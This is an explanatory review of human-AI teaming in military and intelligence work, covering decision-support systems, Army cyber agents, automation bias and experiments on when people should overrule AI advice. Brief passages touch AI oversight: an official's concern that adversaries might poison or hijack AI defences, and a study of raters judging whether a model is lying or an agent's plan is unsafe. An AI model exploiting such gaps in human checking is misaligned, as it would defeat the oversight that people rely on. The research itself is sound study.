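# Human-AI Teaming in National Security: Evidence, Training and Skills

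## What counts as human-AI teaming in national security?

Human-AI teaming means one or more people working with an AI system on the same task, with a person answerable for the result. In national security, that person is usually an operator, who uses or supervises a system during a military or security task, or an analyst, who turns collected information into an assessment for a decision-maker.

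Defence writers often say "human-machine teaming" instead, a phrase associated with a pilot directing a few drones. At least seven countries had programmes for such "loyal wingman" aircraft when Nurkin and Siegel (2023) proposed a wider definition in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They divided a team into the humans, the machines, the interaction between them, and the interfaces (displays and other mechanisms) through which they interact. The machine must be able to make some determinations of its own, which rules out a filing system, but it does not need a physical body. They pointed out that most exchanges between military people and AI already involved algorithms with no physical form, and they wanted the US Department of Defense to count those as teaming too.

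### Three working arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the AI system retrieves and summarises material and the person decides what it means. US Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, works this way with Gabriel Nimbus, the platform that holds the Army's network data. The volume of that data had become a problem. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an official Army story published in June, describes two additions to the platform: NimbusAI, which automates parts of the workflow, and GuardianGPT, a conversational interface. A soldier asks a question in ordinary language, and the software searches the data and turns the results into a briefing. An officer on the project says this lets one analyst do the work of many, but the story includes no measurements to support the claim. The same officer describes soldiers assessing threats that the software has already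 identified, so even here the software determines which activity deserves attention before the analyst starts.

The CIA has similar plans. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). They are meant to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people keep the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The report in Semafor's headline does not count as teaming because AI wrote it with no human involvement.

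In a second arrangement, the software makes a recommendation, such as a target or a course of action, which is a proposed plan for a military task, usually one of several presented to a commander. Army Cyber Command introduced one such tool, GHOSTCREW, in August 2025 for red teams, soldiers who attack their own side's networks to find weak points. GHOSTCREW predicts likely routes of attack and recommends responses, and the soldiers make the final decision, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). For targeting, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated targeting recommendations in Gaza; Ukraine's Delta, which draws recommendations from battlefield sensor data; and the American Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets.

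All of these are decision-support systems, meaning software that offers information or a recommendation which a person can accept or reject.

In the third arrangement, the software acts and a person supervises. AI agents are programs that can carry out steps in a computer system as well as return text. Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of them in April 2026 under a unit called Task Force Lexington. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that by October the command had mapped out a full Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles in analytic support and network analysis. Each agent trains for a work role that soldiers also hold and needs a job-qualification approval before it gets a mission. Soldiers check its output, and if they find errors, they correct its approach and send it back for more training. In August the commander, Lt.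 Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the Army had not let any agent accept operational risk on its own, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs but take final decisions*.

Eubank repeated in October that every agent still worked with a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what the software does. A governance board inside the command decides, task by task, whether an agent may continue without that person. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) also reports Eubank's claim that an agent took two days to finish work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. Eubank did not say what the work was or how good the result was, so the figure is best read as an official claim about speed.

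The same software can move from the second arrangement to the third with no technical change. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine* reports that Brian Hermann, who runs cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency, described such a path in June 2026. At first, people would review and approve each defensive rule that an AI system writes. Once operators felt comfortable, some rules would take effect immediately. Hermann added that the department was not ready to do this at scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the system.

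### Right advice and wrong advice

When a person can accept or reject what software offers, one risk is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, such as when a network defender shuts down a healthy server because the software flagged it. It also produces omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as when the defender misses an intruder the software didn't flag.

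In algorithm aversion, by contrast, a person rejects an automated system's advice even though it is likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues used these categories to sort the answers in a May 2025 experiment. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point classified aircraft as friendly or enemy, saw a recommendation that the researchers attributed to an AI or to a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Such advice has four possible outcomes.

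| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use (appropriate reliance) | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission error) | Correct rejection (appropriate reliance) |

The labels are a little cruder than the concepts. Omission errors have no cell, because the system offered nothing to accept or reject. Someone who rejects correct advice may distrust the software or may just feel sure of their first answer, and Kahn and colleagues concede that their design cannot fully separate the two. A single commission error does not prove bias either. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a person can sensibly rely on it and still accept its one wrong answer. Bias and aversion are patterns over many decisions, and judging them requires knowing how accurate the system is.

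The two errors also trade off against each other. Suppose a system advises on whether an aircraft is friend or enemy and is right 90 times in 100. An operator who accepts all its advice will also be right 90 times. A more sceptical operator who catches eight of the ten mistakes but overrules nine of the 90 correct answers will be right 89 times. The scrutiny may still be worth it if the eight mistakes would have meant firing on friendly aircraft and the nine meant a delay. How often people make each error depends heavily on the task, the system and their training.

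### What the person is supposed to add

Armed forces keep a person in these arrangements because the person should bring something the software lacks, such as context. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a planning cell considering a cyber attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. Some of the network's infrastructure also carries hospital data and maritime traffic control. The cell has to judge proportionality, the legal test that weighs expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In the model, the AI system supplies graphs of alternative outcomes with confidence bounds, while the human operator marks where civilians could suffer and which ethical limits apply. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values themselves and no real operators took part, so the simulation illustrates a division of labour but does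 not test how well people do their part.

People are also supposed to check the advice against evidence that does not come from the same system, but this is not always possible. The cadets had ten or seven seconds to identify aircraft by three features (wing taper, wing tip and tail shape). In some of the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so even a careful cadet could not have told whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out when they counted automation bias. An operator in that position can still accept or reject the advice, but has nothing to base the decision on.

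The last contribution is responsibility. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate. Officers collect and interpret on behalf of people who cannot be there themselves, and they answer for doing it properly. Software cannot take over that accountability. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a long-standing critic of humanlike machines, argues more generally in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, that computers bear no legal or moral responsibility.

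### Why approval is weak evidence of judgement

A person may have the power to approve or refuse and contribute none of this. Economists separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that comes with having the information and taking the initiative. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary working paper from March 2026 by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, applies the distinction to managers who sign off on work that AI has produced. They gave human-resources and finance managers the same five documents with planted errors and varied only the stated author, which was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

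Across the full sample, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, about 23% of the 1,261 surveyed. In that group, managers who believed an AI employee had written the drafts caught 16% fewer errors than those who believed they were checking a tool's output, a drop of about seven percentage points. Their requests for someone else to review the work were 44% higher, and they placed less of the responsibility on themselves and more on the AI system. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's account of the same study, quotes a manager whose workplace had an agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

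The participants were office managers reading job descriptions and budgets, and the result appeared in one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. Firms that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so the charts themselves may not be what made their managers susceptible. The researchers did assign the labels at random, though, and the managers all had the same right to refuse but differed in how closely they read.

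Procedures set in advance can also make an operator's approval less meaningful. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who wrote the orders are at fault. Early reports held that Israeli operators using Lavender had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, much of the judgment was made when commanders set the threshold, and counting individual approvals would miss it.

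An operator's 98% approval rate for recommendations is hard to interpret, because it would fit both a careful reviewer of an excellent system and someone approving recommendations with little scrutiny. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and how many of those the reviewer stopped.

### The dispute over the word "team"

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces the disagreement over what to call the relationship between humans and AI to two papers from the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which the machine is a cooperating colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to augment human intellect, with the person in control of a tool.

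*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, makes the fullest modern case for using "team" in a military setting. It defines a team as a group of interdependent members with their own roles and a common goal, and an AI system can belong to one if it takes on a role and works interdependently. The members need to coordinate and to share a mental model, which is a consistent understanding of the task, the equipment and one another. The committee cites an experiment in which software filled one of three seats in a crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to ask, which slowed the processing of targets, and coordination eventually broke down across the crew. That software was far more limited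 than today's language models, but a designer who considered only the quality of its individual answers would have missed this failure of teamwork.

Critics reply that the word "teaming" implies that AI is a person. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, argues in *Can AI Make the Team?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that calling AI a partner is a mistake because it anthropomorphises a system people should treat as a powerful tool. *There is No "AI" in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021), a report from a University of Maryland laboratory that does security research, stresses that AI lacks qualities on which human teams depend, such as trust and vulnerability. The practical fear is that people will trust the software as they would a colleague and check its work less.

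The National Academies committee accepts much of this. It says that a teammate need not be humanlike, using human-animal teams as its model, and that designers should not encourage people to see AI as human. It also says that calling AI a teammate does not imply any loss of human control. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people can keep those qualifications in mind when they hear the word "teammate".

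The evidence on that is thin and leans towards the critics. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a set of three studies, found that workers who already saw their AI system as a teammate were more accepting of it. When the researchers presented AI as a teammate, people attributed more of a mind to it, and once the analysis accounted for that, the label lowered some measures of acceptance. But acceptance is a poor guide to good decisions. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues is more relevant because it counted the errors people caught. In the only group where the more human label had a clear effect, people caught fewer errors.

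Software can be designed to coordinate well without anyone calling it a colleague, so the committee's strongest argument does not depend on the word. Army Cyber Command, by contrast, gives its agents the same work roles as soldiers. In August and October, Eubank described soldiers checking the agents' work every day, but gave no figure for how many of the agents' errors they catch.

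## When does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

Whether it is worth having a person check an AI's work depends on the baseline, and researchers use two. A team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that show the difference between augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, and synergy, where it does better than either the person or the AI alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so there was augmentation without synergy. When people classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI that was also right 73%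 of the time, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy.

The right baseline depends on whether the AI could do the job alone. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the useful test is augmentation, meaning whether the person does better with the AI than without it. When Army Cyber Command's governance board decides whether an agent may continue without a human check, it needs to know how well the agent performs alone.

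National security studies often compare people using AI only with people working without it. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, built a forecasting platform for a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 events and quantities, such as battle deaths and fuel prices. The system that combined their forecasts with machine predictions was more accurate than a baseline of people without those predictions. The machine predictions came mostly from statistical models that extended past trends, and one sample question dates from September 2019. The main result is therefore evidence of augmentation, but with a much older kind of system than current AI.

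### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The measure has no units, so reviewers can compare a study of diagnostic accuracy with a study of writing quality.

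On average, the experiments found augmentation, meaning that teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but no synergy, because teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The results depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the teams did worse by 0.27. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but that estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. There is stronger statistical evidence that the two types differ than that teams gain on creation tasks. Identifying an aircraft is a decision task, while drafting a course of action is closer to creation.

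Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. Where people alone were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54 but still beat people alone by 0.74. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, offers the plausible explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

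There are several reasons not to apply these averages directly to a command post. Nearly all the variation between results (about 98%) reflected real differences between studies, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the team, because random error has usually inflated the higher score. In more than 95% of cases the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Every experiment took place in an artificial setting and gave participants one task at a time, while few operators have only one task to handle.

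### Generative AI has not reversed the average

Most of those experiments tested older AI that returned a label or a prediction. The later studies showed some sign of improvement. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The review's three authors also thought that generative AI, which can draft and redraft with a person, was a promising route to synergy.

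Their newer synthesis does not support that so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, all on generative AI. As of 26 October 2026, human-AI teams did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Dropping eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

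AI agents did almost all the work on this review, including finding papers and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different developer checked 30 more. The model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no errors in the figures it checked. These are small audits, and errors in the early stages could carry through to the results.

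The shortfall also rests on a small part of the evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and the rest cannot show whether people improved on the AI. Peer review takes time, so many of the models in these papers are probably a generation or more behind those in use in late 2026. A stronger AI would normally help a person more, but it would also be harder to improve on, as the arithmetic below shows.

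Studies that divided the work between the person and the AI had better results on both measures. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those studies may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues think the pessimism comes partly from how researchers design experiments. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (first posted December 2025, revised August 2026), re-analyzes the 74 studies in the 2024 review. The typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session and never told them whether they had been right, so they had little chance to find out where the AI was weak.

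Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the correct answers as they went along. In those studies, which supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes, the average g for person and AI together was +0.12 relative to the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 in the rest. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe.

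This evidence is limited and only suggestive. The +0.30 estimate rests on 24 effect sizes from at most five publications, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The evidence that feedback goes with better results is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces synergy. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other features of the ten may explain the difference. Their tasks included rating beer reviews, answering law-school admission questions and sorting pictures of leaves. In three studies with case-by-case data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI when the task offered useful cues. This brings a team's accuracy closer to the AI's but does not necessarily raise it above the AI's.

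Feedback also depends on finding out the right answer soon. A baggage screener can check by opening the bag, but an analyst who judges a foreign leader's intentions may wait years for an answer or never get one. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

### The arithmetic of overruling an AI

A short formula shows why it is hard to improve on a strong AI. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the probability that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and *w* the probability that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then:

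team accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

The AI alone scores *a*, so the team beats it only if:

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × (1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person rejects 5% of its right advice, then in 1,000 cases the person turns 45 of the AI's 900 right answers into wrong ones. For the two together to do better than the AI alone, the person must correct more than 45 of its 100 mistakes.

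If the AI's accuracy rises to 97% and the person's habits stay the same, then out of 1,000 cases the person spoils about 48 of the AI's 970 right answers, while the AI makes only 30 mistakes. Even correcting all 30 would leave the team less accurate than the AI alone. A person who rejects 5% of the AI's right answers cannot improve on an AI that is more than about 95.2% accurate, however good they are at catching errors. To beat the 97% system while catching half its errors, a person would have to reject no more than about 1.5% of its right answers.

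Real data fit the same pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts for two of those studies. The knee study used a simulated AI, and the bowel study used a real product.

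| | Knee scans (12 radiologists) | Bowel-lesion videos (21 endoscopists) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Right AI answers the clinicians spoiled | 20% | 5.5% |
| AI errors they corrected | 66% | 42% |
| AI errors they had to correct to beat the AI | 81% | 15% |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists were much better than the endoscopists at correcting the AI's errors, but they still did worse than the AI because they rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists missed most of the AI's errors but did better than it overall. Judging reviewers only by the errors they catch would wrongly rank the radiologists above the endoscopists.

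Campagner and colleagues also prove that, if people never abandon an answer on which they and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold. People must be right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer against the AI's, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when they switch to its answer. The radiologists did not meet the first condition, since they were wrong in 238 of the 440 cases where they held out against the AI. Three of the seven studies showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians alone had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI.

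An estimate of *w* in the formula is probably too optimistic if it comes from testing people without the AI, because seeing the AI's answer can change how well they do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 online raters were given 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, panels of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. The raters were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so the drop may have other causes.

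### Dividing the cases

People can improve on the accuracy of a stronger AI if they can overrule it only in some cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that needed fact-checking. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, because people could not overrule the AI's correct answers on the other 1,638 sentences.

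When raters saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, the combined score reached 91.3%. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped. Each human answer also combined the votes of several raters, which takes more labour than most units could spare.

The method requires an AI whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, and such an AI is not always available. Shi and colleagues found that unaided panels were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all 3,957 questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, against the model's 65.3%. But across 260 combinations of data, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for choosing between person and AI averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two.

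A second person can take the place of a confidence score. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and everyone's errors are independent. The method is then right 96% of the time when the AI is right (*c* = 0.96) and 64% of the time when the AI is wrong (*w* = 0.64). Its overall accuracy is 92.8% with a 90% accurate AI and 95.0% with a 97% accurate AI, so in the second case the AI alone is again better. The independence assumption is optimistic, because people and AIs often get the same hard cases wrong. On six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the method beat a three-person majority vote by up to 10 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

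### Errors with different costs, and questions without answers

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose an AI recommends disconnecting computers that it believes an intruder has reached, and 970 of its 1,000 recommendations are right. A reviewer blocks 20 of the 30 wrong ones and mistakenly blocks 48 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 97% to 94.2%, so by that measure the AI does better alone. But if disconnecting a healthy machine does more than 2.4 times as much damage as leaving an infected one connected (48 divided by 20), the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause, not counting the time they spend. That might well be true on a network that controls air defence radars. If the intruder is about to wipe the infected machines, the reviewer does more harm than good.

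Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 review that it may be worth keeping people even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if the people reduce rare and very serious errors. Whether they do has to be checked for those errors in particular. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided panels recognised 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans, while panels with AI help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. The panels with AI help were better at recognising safe plans, so an average over both kinds of plan would hide the more important drop in recognising unsafe ones.

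The rule for combining answers should also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a system and an operator each wrongly label 5% of friendly aircraft as hostile and each miss 10% of hostile ones, and their errors are independent. If both must say "hostile" before anyone fires, the team wrongly labels only 0.25% of friendly aircraft but misses 19% of hostile ones. If either can trigger the shot, the team misses only 1% of hostile aircraft but wrongly labels nearly 10% of friendly ones. Choosing between these rules requires deciding how much worse one error is than the other, and that decision belongs to a commander and the law.

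All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns the right answer. Experiments depend on this too, so Shi and colleagues included only datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were reliable. Much military and intelligence work would not meet that standard. A commander carries out one course of action and never sees how the others would have gone, so nobody can calculate *a* for the system that ranked them. An unmeasured AI may be worse than the staff or far better.

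Other judgements, such as proportionality, can't be checked against a correct answer because they are about values. Jain and colleagues argue that on questions of human preference, people are more accurate than an AI by definition. That is true of people collectively, but any one officer can still be wrong, and two officers with the same facts may disagree. The officer decides because the officer is accountable for the result, and an AI could not be accountable even if it matched past officers' decisions 97% of the time.

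## How often do people follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

A team's accuracy depends on how often people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. The best-known attempt to measure both in military decisions is a test in which people identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile.

### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the test to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents. The survey took place in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year.

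Participants first learned which features marked an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each. They then did ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, under time pressure and with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer. No AI system was involved, so the results show how people respond to a sentence about an AI's answer, which was right only about half the time.

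People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but that figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. There were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so the adviser must have disagreed with people in about half the rounds. If people almost never changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched to the adviser's answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

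Rates of following or rejecting advice are easy to misread because studies calculate them from different totals. In an experiment on visual judgements in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, advice contradicted people's first answers in 36% of rounds. People reversed 29.5% of those answers, which means they changed their answer because of contradicting advice in about 11% of all rounds.

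Most participants in the aircraft test had little skill at the task, averaging 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The source of the advice had a less consistent effect. A fully tested human analyst changed more minds than a fully tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, people were more willing to listen to the algorithm.

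The researchers were most interested in what people already knew about AI, and predicted a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Their index of AI background combined a two-question quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

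This curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was an improvement. Someone who changes 16% of the time may be sensibly sceptical or may be ignoring good advice. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. To look at errors more directly, Horowitz and Kahn's appendix takes people who had done badly in practice and compares the changes that corrected a mistake with those that introduced one. Among those who knew least about AI, around half the changes were corrections, which is what someone would achieve by guessing and giving way indiscriminately. Among those who knew most, nearly 70% were corrections.

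### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%. The public did so in 143 of 1,592 rounds, or 9.0%. Cadets and the public rejected right advice at almost the same recorded rates, 44.4% and 45.1%.

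These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because about half the rounds in the denominator contained right advice. The 516 rounds reported for cadets are close to the roughly 524 expected if the denominator includes every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions). A statistical model fitted only to the wrong-advice rounds estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

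Even that base understates how often participants gave up a right answer, because it includes rounds in which they had already picked the wrong answer and the AI agreed. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds and the public 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, cadets gave up a right answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35%.

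| Rounds counted (easier rounds with AI advice only) | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Public who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate from practice scores) | about 10% | about 35% |

The rough estimates are probably too low. The practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, so people's first answers were probably less accurate in the real rounds. Dividing by a smaller number of correct first answers would make the rates higher.

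The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If the AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the study counted cadets as rejecting right advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89%. That rate is hard to believe, because cadets who scored 77% in practice would have picked the right answer in most of those rounds before seeing the AI's advice. The study defined following advice as switching to match it, so the most likely explanation is that the 229 include many rounds in which cadets kept an answer the AI had confirmed.

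If so, the true rate of algorithm aversion is much lower than 44.4%, though the published totals are not enough to calculate it. The study's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups would also be weaker. So would its conclusion that cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice, because a measure that mostly counts agreement would come out near 45% for almost any group.

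### Did military education make the difference?

The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is stronger. The model's 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. The model also adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and AI background, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not fully explain the gap.

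The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but they concede that their study cannot identify the cause. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may already have been more careful when they arrived. They were also more likely to be men (72%, compared with 43% of the public sample) and to have studied science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). All the cadets attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries.

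The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets took theirs after chatbots had become common. The researchers argue that this matters little because the task does not depend on technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. Even if that is true of the average person, university students in 2025 may have responded to an AI adviser differently than students did in 2022, since many had spent two years seeing chatbots produce made-up answers.

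The paper's own model gives a reason to doubt that AI knowledge was the cause. Once it separated cadets from the public, AI background had no detectable relationship with following wrong advice, and neither did practice scores or trust in AI. The survey's measures of AI knowledge did not capture whatever protected the cadets. It could have been military training, conscientiousness, or cadets taking a question about enemy aircraft more seriously than members of an online panel do.

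Testing first-year and final-year cadets at the same time would help, and randomly assigning some of them to an AI course would help more. For now, the comparison shows that results from the public do not carry over to future officers. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently.

The design also leaves out omission errors, so it cannot show whether people become less watchful when an AI stays silent. Experience may not prevent this. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

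### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to advice much more often when they could not check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were directing a drone and that mistakes would kill civilians, including children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each picture to mark enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire.

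The robot told participants it could make mistakes. It did not analyse the pictures, and it disagreed with each participant in half the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right. In the first experiment, with 135 American undergraduates, participants reversed their answers in 58.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 American adults online, they reversed their answers in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

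Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. But the participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to an adviser you think is better, so their mistake was overestimating the robot.

They had little chance to correct that estimate, since nobody told them whether they had been right. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. If errors are independent, someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with a 90% accurate adviser in about a third of rounds, and with a random one in half. Over 12 rounds, that is about four disagreements versus six, a difference few people would notice.

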